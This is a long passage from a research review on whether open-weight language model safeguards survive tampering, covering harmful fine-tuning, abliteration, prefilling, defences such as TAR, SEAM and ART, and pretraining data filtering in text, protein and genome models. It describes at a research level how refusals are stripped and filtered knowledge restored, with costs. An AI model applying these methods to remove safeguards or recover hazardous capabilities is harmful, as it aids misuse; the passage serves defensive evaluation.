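After tampering, chat versions of Qwen3 models had lower harmfulness scores than their base models, but chat versions of Llama models had higher ones. If chat training made safeguards harder to remove, the chat versions should have scored lower in both families.

The table shows average scores after malicious tampering, as measured by a second StrongREJECT scorer. This scorer is a small model fine-tuned to imitate the main one. Its scores are lower than the main scorer's but follow the same pattern.

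| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion weights | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The components of the main score help explain the difference. After malicious tampering, the base and chat versions of Llama-3-8B both refused about 10% of harmful requests, but the chat version's answers were slightly more specific and convincing. Its earlier training had made it better at following instructions, and this seems to have carried over to harmful ones. The gap was larger for the model with 1 billion weights, and its chat version also refused less often.

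After tampering, the chat version of Qwen3-4B refused 15% of the time, compared with 9% for the base version, and gave somewhat poorer answers when it complied. At 8 billion weights, the difference in refusals almost disappeared, and the chat version's remaining advantage came mostly from giving worse answers. Hossain and colleagues treat this as a possible but modest improvement in tamper resistance. The worst-case harmfulness scores for Qwen3-4B were 0.85 for the chat version and 0.89 for the base version, so an attacker could still get very harmful-looking answers from either.

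Small models can also seem resistant because they are less capable. After malicious tampering, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B had an average score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-weight base model. Their refusal rates were almost the same, at 12% and 10%, so the smaller model scored lower mostly because it wrote worse answers.

The absolute numbers depend noticeably on the scorer. For the chat version of Llama-3-8B, the main scorer gave an average of 0.85 and the second gave 0.76. For Qwen3-4B the figures were 0.76 and 0.62. The comparisons between base and chat versions are therefore more reliable than any particular threshold, including 0.74.

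### Larger models and the cost of removal

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* calls the 21 models leading open-weight models. They may be popular, but they are small compared with Kimi K3, which has 350 times as many weights as the largest of them.

Hossain and colleagues also ran a shorter test on two larger models, with 30 attempts per search. After light fine-tuning on harmful data, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. The chat version of Llama-3-70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-weight counterpart. After a second kind of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.89. These results give no sign that size protects refusals, though the test covered only two larger models.

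Dombrowski and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B also complied with far more harmful requests after fine-tuning. They used eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors. These are expensive, but anyone who wants to use a model of this size needs powerful hardware anyway, so removing the refusals may add fairly little to the total cost. For open-weight systems in general, the UK AI Security Institute says that people can remove safeguards "quickly and cheaply".

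The search in TamperBench takes more compute than a single successful fine-tune because it repeats the process many times. But only one person has to run it. That person can then share the stripped model, and others can download and use it without repeating the search.

Fine-tuning isn't the only route, because users can also weaken safeguards without any training, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out.

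### How much help a stripped model gives

A high StrongREJECT score is weak evidence that a model would help someone cause serious harm. The score measures how specific and convincing an answer is, but a specific, convincing answer can still be wrong, and a mistake in a technical procedure may make the whole procedure fail.

Other harmfulness tests agree with StrongREJECT only in part. Hossain and colleagues checked whether tampering that raised a model's StrongREJECT score also raised its scores on three other tests. They found correlations of 0.71, 0.66 and 0.54, where 1 would mean the two scores always moved together. The 0.66 was for the questions on biological, chemical and cyber attacks that Dombrowski and colleagues wrote for their toolkit. So tampering that raises one score usually raises the others, but a model's exact score is a poor guide to how it would do on the most dangerous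 requests.

A model can lose its refusals and still lack the ability to do much damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned its gpt-oss models and reported that they stayed below its thresholds for high capability. This is a more direct test of danger than a refusal rate. However, OpenAI was assessing its own models, which date from 2025. More capable open-weight models have come out since, and the gpt-oss result is little evidence of whether those are dangerous.

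Trials with people could measure real help more directly, but few exist. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 20 participants, which Beam's developer ran before launch. Participants had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, using only Beam or only Kimi K3, without knowing which. The developer concluded that neither model gave novices material help.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and one unusual participant had a large effect on the results. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also covered only one virus, and writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory.

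A trial to measure what removing refusals adds would need three groups of novices: one with the original model, one with a copy with refusals removed, and one with only ordinary sources such as a search engine. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of the safeguards, and comparing them with the third would show whether the model mattered at all. Until such trials are run, the evidence that people can remove refusals will be much stronger than the evidence about what they gain by doing so.

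### What would count as survival

A reasonable test for accidental loss of refusals is whether the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests stays close to the original after the kinds of fine-tuning that customers normally do. The test should cover both broad instruction data and narrow tasks, and check that the model still writes coherent answers. Each run should be repeated, because chance alone can shift the result by many points. By this standard, refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiments usually survived fine-tuning on narrow tasks but usually failed after training on general instructions.

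The standard for deliberate removal must be tougher, because the attacker chooses the method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must examine the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Refusals would survive such a test if a serious search found no version of the model that answered harmful requests and kept most of its general ability. A low score on harmful tasks would not count as survival if the model already lacked the ability to do them.

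Refusals are unlikely to survive unlimited retraining, since someone with enough data and money could in effect train a new model. Any claim that they survive therefore has to specify how much effort was used to remove them. TamperBench partly sets that amount by allowing 40 attempts for each kind of tampering, but it reports the result after those attempts, not how much training it took to make each model fail.

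*TamperTest* instead tracks a model's safety and general abilities throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into a single measure of resistance. This measure can distinguish between two models that both end up answering everything, if one took far more training to get there. Cao and colleagues' harmless fine-tunes suggest that ordinary models' refusals weaken early. In the runs they tracked that ended with weakened refusals, compliance typically rose by 22 points, 9 of them in the first eighth of the training.

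## Training methods meant to resist tampering

Ordinary models lose their refusals early in fine-tuning, so some researchers have developed training methods meant to make safeguards more tamper-resistant. The more effort, data and money it takes to make a safeguard fail, the more tamper-resistant it is.

Training a model to resist jailbreaks doesn't necessarily protect it against tampering. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, and it leaves the weights unchanged. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Llama-3-8B with extra training against jailbreaks. It resisted them as released, but after fine-tuning attacks, an average of 84.8% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat version.

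Enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim, as Casper and colleagues put it, is to make harmful fine-tuning onerous. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker won't use a large fraction of the computing power that pretraining required. Researchers usually measure resistance in fine-tuning steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights based on a small batch of examples.

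### How TAR works

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), repeatedly attacks the model during training and adjusts its weights until the attacks stop working. One version blocks knowledge related to biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and another preserves the model's refusals. Both start from a model that already has a safeguard, which can be fragile. In the first version, this safeguard scrambles the model's internal representation of the dangerous subject.

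An inner loop then simulates an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model for 64 steps to restore the harmful behaviour, using an attack from a varied set. An outer loop measures how well the attack worked and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. It also checks the original model on harmless text and corrects for lost ability. For the knowledge version, Tamirisa and colleagues ran the outer loop 750 times.

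In slightly simplified notation, the training looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[T(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · K(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights that a simulated attack produces from θ. T is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low if the attacked copy is still safe, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. K is low if the unattacked model keeps its ordinary ability. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 and 1.

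The second term has two parts:

K(θ) = E[L(θ, x) + ‖h(θ, x) − h(θ₀, x)‖²]

In this formula, x is a piece of harmless text, L is the usual loss for predicting its next token, h is the model's internal activity as it processes the text, and θ₀ is the model's weights before tamper-resistance training. The squared difference penalises any change in how the model processes harmless text.

The results depend heavily on the choice of T. Earlier researchers had tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attack recovered. They got better results by maximising entropy, so that the attacked copy spreads its predictions as evenly as possible over all possible next tokens. If this works, the attacker ends up with a model that can only guess about the dangerous subject. For the refusal version,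 they used a preference loss, which is low when the attacked copy favours refusals over harmful answers.

TAR approximates how each original weight affects the result of a whole simulated attack, because an exact calculation may not be feasible. It calculates the change that would make the attacked copy safer, then applies that change to the original weights.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the knowledge version on Llama-3-8B with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP hazardous-knowledge questions, where random guessing would score about 25%, and on unrelated subjects.

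| Subject | Ordinary model | TAR, before attacks | TAR, average after attacks | Unrelated subjects, ordinary / TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% / 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% / 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% / 60.7% |

No other method tested kept biology accuracy below 61% after the attacks. But TAR lowered the model's scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points, and it failed against some attacks, which the average accuracy after attacks doesn't show. Six of the 26 biology attacks brought accuracy back above 50%, and the most successful raised it to 68%, almost as high as the ordinary model's.

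The refusal version gave much less protection. After tampering, 63.9% of jailbreak attempts against it succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. The refusal version's score on a test of conversational ability also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Other kinds of defence

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, sort fifteen defences by their intended effect on an attacker. Anchoring defences, including TAR, are meant to stop fine-tuning from making the model harmful. Self-destruction defences let the model become harmful but are meant to make it useless in the process.

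Some anchoring methods disrupt the model's internal representations of harmful material. RepNoise, for example, pushes the internal activity that harmful text produces towards random noise, so that fine-tuning has less to build on. Others, such as Vaccine, train the model to keep refusing despite disturbances to its internal activity, in the hope that it will also tolerate the changes that fine-tuning makes.

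SEAM is a self-destruction method. During training, the gradient of a loss gives the direction in which to change the weights to reduce that loss fastest (strictly, the opposite of the gradient). SEAM shapes the weights so that the gradients for harmful and ordinary tasks point in opposite directions, by minimising

cos(gradient on harmful answers, gradient on ordinary answers)

The cosine is 1 when the two directions match and −1 when they are opposite. When it is near −1, each step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at other tasks. SDD, another self-destruction method, trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. Training this habit away is meant to also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

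Zloczower and colleagues argue that all fifteen methods prepare the model for a limited attacker, such as one who makes small changes or trains briefly, and that nothing enforces those limits after release. The attacker can study the finished defence before deciding how long to train. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) presents impossibility results for methods that try to slow harmful fine-tuning, and suggests cryptography or changes to model architecture as more promising directions.

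### The dispute over durability

An early version of the TAR paper reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the original attacks on the model that TAR's developers had released. They used the developers' code and ran each attack five times, varying only the randomness. The published results were within the range they found. But the most successful run of each attack brought accuracy on the biology questions above 60%, close to the original Llama model's score, so an attacker who failed the first time could try again.

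RepNoise had a similar problem. Its developers' code always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, some runs made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

They also found that TAR did not remove the knowledge it was supposed to block. Fine-tuning on text unrelated to bioweapons restored much of the model's accuracy, which suggests that the knowledge was still there. An earlier TAR model had scored near chance on the standard test but above 45% when it could answer in its own words. The developers' second model did not have this flaw, but it responded badly to harmless biology questions.

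Qi and colleagues want claims about tamper resistance to be more like the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. TAR's developers described their attacker but reported an average over many attacks, which would be a poor guide to what the strongest attacker could do. In the early version's biology test, 20 of the 28 attacks were variants of the same fine-tuning on the same data.

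Across the field, Casper and colleagues found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while the best result in tests by other researchers is around several hundred steps. A step usually uses several examples, and at 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples make about 310 steps. The difference in units may therefore explain some of the apparent gap, but it can't explain the TAR dispute, where both sides counted steps.

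Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences against prolonged fine-tuning. They applied each defence to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned every protected model for 3,375 steps at each of three speeds. All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than at release, with an average rise of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. At the highest speed, the protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose over the same stretch of training as in the unprotected model, so the defences can't have delayed it by much.

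The count of 72 out of 72 includes rises as small as 0.022, so it makes the defences look more uniform than they were. A defence called VAA kept the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout, but the protected model had already lost a lot of ability before the attack began, scoring 0.425 on general questions compared with 0.664 for the unprotected version. On Qwen3-8B, VAA behaved more like a self-destruction method, as the model's general score fell from 0.455 to 0.255 while it became more harmful. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once and did not test TAR, RepNoise or SEAM.

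### TamperBench on defended models

Five of the 21 models in the TamperBench experiments were published versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences. Hossain and colleagues found partial improvements in only two, which used the defences CRL and TAR. CRL, which disrupts harmful internal representations, reduced the average harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. After malicious fine-tuning, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL.

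TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also greatly reduced the model's general performance. Before tampering, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary model and 0.10 for guessing. About 0.08 of the 0.27 drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Since StrongREJECT gives lower scores to vague or unconvincing answers, some of TAR's apparent resistance may come from the model's general decline.

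Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, using the settings recommended by the defences' developers. On the two chat models, four of the defences changed average harmfulness after malicious tampering by at most 0.04 compared with no defence. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, but average harmfulness after tampering was still at least 0.70. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

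The defences did better against a weak attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its data harmful, then searched for better settings for two of the defences. For Qwen3-8B with Booster, a defence that also simulates attacks during training, the new settings lowered the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. For the base version of Llama-3-8B with Booster, they lowered it only from 0.56 to 0.41. The full-strength attack still brought every model's score to at least 0.82.

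### Tampering without fine-tuning

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM against abliteration and prefilling, neither of which involves fine-tuning. Abliteration is a form of tampering that removes the internal direction Arditi and colleagues linked to refusal. Prefilling supplies the opening of the model's answer and doesn't change the weights, so it counts as a jailbreak.

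Across several models and three sets of harmful requests, these interventions raised the success rate to between 16% and 96%. The starting rate was below 10% in every case except one, where the 8-billion-weight TAR model already answered 29% of the requests in one set. SEAM gave little protection against abliteration. On Llama-3.1-8B, abliteration raised the success rate from 0–2% to 73–96% with SEAM, depending on the requests, and to 85–97% without it. This makes sense, because SEAM is designed to damage the model when someone trains it on harmful answers, and abliteration involves no training.

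TAR held up better. After abliteration, the protected model answered 26% of the requests in one set and 62% in another. For the third set, Kuo and colleagues report both 33% and 77% for what they describe as the same search. They also counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the edit worked, which favours the attacker. When they used a single variant, chosen in advance on other requests, the attack succeeded on 58% of the first set against SEAM and 6% against TAR. TAR again made the model much less capable. Accuracy on MMLU, an easier test related to MMLU-Pro, was 47.4% with TAR, 63.0% with SEAM and 68.0% with neither.

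*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports the same weakness in three other open-weight models, including a small Llama with a self-destruction safeguard. It recommends testing safeguards before release against changes to prompts and internal activity as well as weights.

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Like TAR, it simulates an attack during training, in this case abliteration. At each step, ART finds the layer where removing the refusal direction does the most damage, then adjusts the weights so that the edited model is worse at producing harmful answers. On a small Gemma model, ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. It also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

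Resistance to abliteration did not carry over to fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. With ART and TAR combined, abliteration succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%. This was the best overall result among the defences compared, but an attacker would still get answers to a large share of harmful requests. With TAR alone, abliteration succeeded 83% of the time in this experiment, far above the 26% in the earlier one, so the figures depend heavily on how the researchers set up the training and the attack.

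### Measuring resistance over time

*TamperTest* measures resistance over the whole attack, starting from a score at each step t:

tamper resistance score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the area under this score from the start of the attack to the end:

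tamper resistance integral = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

TamperTest estimates it from measurements taken every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. The published values lie between 0 and 1, so they seem to be averages per step.

Suppose two models both start with safety of 0.7 and capability of 0.6, which multiply to a score of 0.42. After 500 steps, both have safety of 0.3 and unchanged capability, for a score of 0.18. If the first model's safeguard fails at step 400, its average score is (400 × 0.42 + 100 × 0.18) / 500 = 0.37. If the second model's fails at step 50, its average is 0.20. A test based only on the starting and final scores would give both models the same result.

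Multiplying the two scores prevents a model from getting a high result by becoming useless. TAR came last of eleven models on this measure, at 0.145 (0.161 in the paper's text). Its average safety score was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly. That is well below the 25% expected by chance on four-option questions, which suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

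The integral doesn't separate resistance to tampering from what a model already knew, so a model that never learned much biology can score well without any defence. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model had the top score, 0.358, with no special protection against tampering. The best of the three defended Llama models scored 0.321, and an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.316. With only 100 questions per test, that difference is too small to show that the defence helped.

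### What resistance costs an attacker

The number of fine-tuning steps a defence withstands is convenient for comparing defences, but it does not measure the time and money an attack takes. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If so, raising a defence's resistance from several hundred steps to several thousand would be a technical advance but still not much of an obstacle. Very large models would cost more to fine-tune. An attacker may also need to run several attempts and find training data, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a barrier the data would be.

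A defence can be useful without stopping everyone. Qi and colleagues accept that current methods may make tampering harder for some attackers, and that protection against accidental loss of refusals would be worthwhile even if experts could defeat it. Someone who follows a standard recipe, gets a broken model and doesn't know why may give up. The results for CRL after harmless fine-tuning, and for Booster against the weak attack, give this argument some support.

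Tamper resistance is less convincing as a defence against determined misuse, since unskilled users can download a copy of the model from which someone else has stripped the safeguards. AI systems can also supply some of the missing skill. According to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, once a bad actor has a model that can help with the engineering, tamper resistance depends largely on how much the tampering costs. A defence that relies on the attacker's inexperience will therefore weaken as coding assistants improve.

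## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering removes dangerous material before pretraining so that the model never learns it, whereas tamper-resistant training tries to block access to knowledge the model already has. If filtering works, the model cannot help with a dangerous task unless an attacker finds the missing material and teaches it to the model.

### How a filter sorts the data

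A pretraining dataset can hold hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter with two stages. The first stage checked each document against a list of key terms, which a language model had picked out from 24,453 biology papers related to biological threats. Any document containing at least two of the terms went on to the second stage. Checking for terms takes little computing power, and it cleared more than 90% of the documents. In the second stage, a small classifier scored how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The classifier used about 0.83% of the computing power needed to train the model itself.

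Any such filter will miss some dangerous documents and throw away some harmless ones. Suppose that a million documents include 1,000 dangerous ones. A first screen that catches 95% of these, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, sends on 950 dangerous documents and 49,950 harmless ones. If the developer deleted them all, 98% of the deleted documents would be harmless. A second screen that clears 90% of the harmless documents rescues about 45,000 of them. But if it also clears 5% of the dangerous ones, another 48 or so get into the training data. (These numbers are illustrative.)

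A filter can keep more useful text by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so as a stand-in they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. One document in their data was about growing vegetables in water and mentioned food poisoning only in passing, so a token filter could remove the mention and keep the rest. Filtering by token reduced medical ability as much as filtering by document did, with less harm to the models' knowledge of biology.

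Rathi and Radford's results also depended heavily on accurate labels. When they deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, and a large enough model may still learn the harmless subjects from what is left. In their tests, though, the more aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

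### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data, keeping the design and amount of training the same, so any difference between them should come from the filter.

Most of the filtering was cruder than the two-stage design and used only the word list. For the first 500 billion tokens of both main filtered models' training data, this meant dropping every document the list flagged, 8.42% of the total. The two models differed only in the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more specialised text. For those tokens, the "strong filter" again used only the word list and removed 9.36% of documents, while the "weak filter" used both stages and removed 4.96%.

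O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned using the biology questions from WMDP. They first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, when guessing should score 25%. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On the fixed multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful subjects.

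O'Brien and colleagues found that the filter caused no apparent overall loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post, however, reports a small drop in general knowledge with the strong filter. It concludes that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much, since the models performed well without roughly a tenth of their data.

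O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, which took about 10,000 steps. Every model's score rose, but according to EleutherAI the filtered models still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one at the end. The circuit-breaking model returned to the unfiltered level after only a little fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text also undid circuit breaking quickly, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. A company that adapts a filtered model for harmless purposes is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

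This was more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after pretraining. But 305 million tokens is still a small amount of training, about 0.06% of what the models had already been trained on. The extra steps would cost an attacker little, and O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to get. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and they suggest that collecting good material for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help.

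The models were also less capable than other open-weight models of the same size. They had no chat training, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped adding training data once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP biology test.

### Weaker results from Anthropic and OpenAI

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a smaller effect from an experiment at Anthropic. They filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on harmful-knowledge questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

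(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Scores on harmless tests did not drop significantly. The unfiltered model had little harmful knowledge to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the filter would affect a much more knowledgeable model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well in testing but badly in use. Of the six kinds they compared, the most accurate was a large language model with written instructions on what to flag. It was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they used it only to check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. This two-step filter slightly increased harmful knowledge in the model trained on the filtered data, while the small classifier alone reduced it. They had tested the classifiers on documents written by AI, and they suspect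 that real web pages were too different from these.

OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data appears to have had no effect on the model's biology scores. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filter for hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. After training both models to stop refusing, they found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.

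The comparison mostly tests the effect of halving the data, which is a much weaker measure than removing it. A model trained on half of the papers on a subject may still be exposed to most of the important facts. The comparison is also between two different products, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had matched training runs. Wallace and colleagues suggest that if the extra biology data made so little difference, attackers may not gain much by adding it back. That would be reassuring only if the model lacked the knowledge, and its scores suggest that it doesn't.

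### Protein and genome models

Some open-weight models learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to study proteins and genomes. Few have any protection against misuse. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of the models it covered, and for 1.4% of those that were not language models. Developers who do add a safeguard have often left data on viruses out of the training set.

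In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues measured how well filtering works. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, using the design of ESM-2, a well-known family of protein models, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They then tested how well each model could fill in hidden parts of a protein's sequence. Filtering made all the models worse at this for viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged.

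The gap grew with model size. From the smallest to the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it. On non-viral proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 for both kinds of model. The filter's effect varied considerably between virus families. One family accounted for more than three quarters of the largest model's loss on hidden sequences, and for some others the filter made almost no difference to predictions about mutations.

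Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance at every size. The table gives the computing cost of matching the unfiltered model's performance. All the figures except the $47–79 come from converting Maiwald and colleagues' estimates of computing work to dollars at the same price, $4 per hour for an Nvidia H100 processor.

| Model size (weights) | Filling in viral proteins | Predicting effects of mutations |
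|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under $0.15 | no clear loss to recover |
| 150 million | about $1–1.50 | no clear loss to recover |
| 650 million | about $14–15 | about $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | about $16–23 |

The recovered models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was less than a tenth of the gap they had closed. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance could account for some of the differences between sizes.

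The evidence from Evo 2, an open-weight model of genomes, is less clear. Its developers left viruses that infect people, animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on 110 genomes of these viruses. It became much better at predicting those genomes, but on 12 others held back from fine-tuning, its improvement over a version fine-tuned on harmless viruses was not statistically significant.

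Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could pick out worrying mutations in a virus it had not been trained on. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a specialised tool scored 0.8. They had no unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare with, so it isn't clear how much ability the filter had removed or how much of that the fine-tuning restored.

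Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested Evo 2 with BioRiskEval, their set of evaluations for such models. Fine-tuning worked better for new viruses that closely resembled those in the fine-tuning data. For close relatives, less than an hour of fine-tuning on one H100 enabled the model to predict their genomes as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training. For more distant relatives, much longer fine-tuning gave a limited improvement in one case and no significant improvement in the other.

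The model's predictions about mutations also improved. Their average correlation with laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after about 29 hours of processor time, close to the score of an ESM-2 model whose training data had included viruses. Wei and colleagues consider the correlation modest and say that the model's abilities cannot easily be exploited. The result may therefore reflect the limited ability of the unfiltered models as much as the weakness of the filter.

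### Why the results differ

*Deep Ignorance* and the protein study reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether filtering is durable, yet the attacks they describe cost similar amounts. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one complete fine-tuning run against a *Deep Ignorance* model would cost about $50. They say such a run recovers the lost performance, but EleutherAI reports that the filtered models were still behind at the end, so full recovery may cost more. Even at several times the price, most people who know how to fine-tune a model could afford it. O'Brien and colleagues call filtering durable because it outlasts other safeguards, while Maiwald and colleagues call it not durable because an attacker can afford to undo it.

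These prices leave out the cost of finding the data, which differs between the two cases. Text that explains how to do something dangerous may be scattered, incomplete or wrong, and sorting it takes expertise. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, so an attacker can download them. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the most sensitive biological data. Their protein models offer some support for this, because a model that lacked data on one family of viruses learned little about it from the others. Such controls would probably have to cover whole groups of related viruses, since withholding a single species did not stop Evo 2 from learning to predict it from its relatives.

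How well filtering works also depends on the behaviour it is meant to prevent. O'Brien and colleagues point to other experiments in which filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer, and sometimes made them easier to manipulate. They suggest that a model needs precise facts from a small share of documents to give technical help. Being rude, or trying to comply with a harmful request, takes no special knowledge. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) draws a similar distinction between offensive text and help with weapons. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has worked better for whole fields of science than for niche topics.

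Larger models seem to lose more from filtering, at least at the sizes tested so far. Rathi and Radford's largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computing power about thirtyfold.

The evidence on how model size affects recovery is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. Part of the disagreement may arise because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount.

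Both studies used models much smaller than today's leading open-weight models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

### A model can look things up

Filtering controls what a model learns in training, but many models can now search the web or read documents that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use supplied text, with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given the right one.

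A person who can find the right document can also read it, so the model adds little when a single abstract answers the question. It might help more with a long task, by choosing between sources, explaining them to a beginner and noticing mistakes. The test did not measure that kind of help.

Another response is to combine safeguards. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract. But no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the documents.

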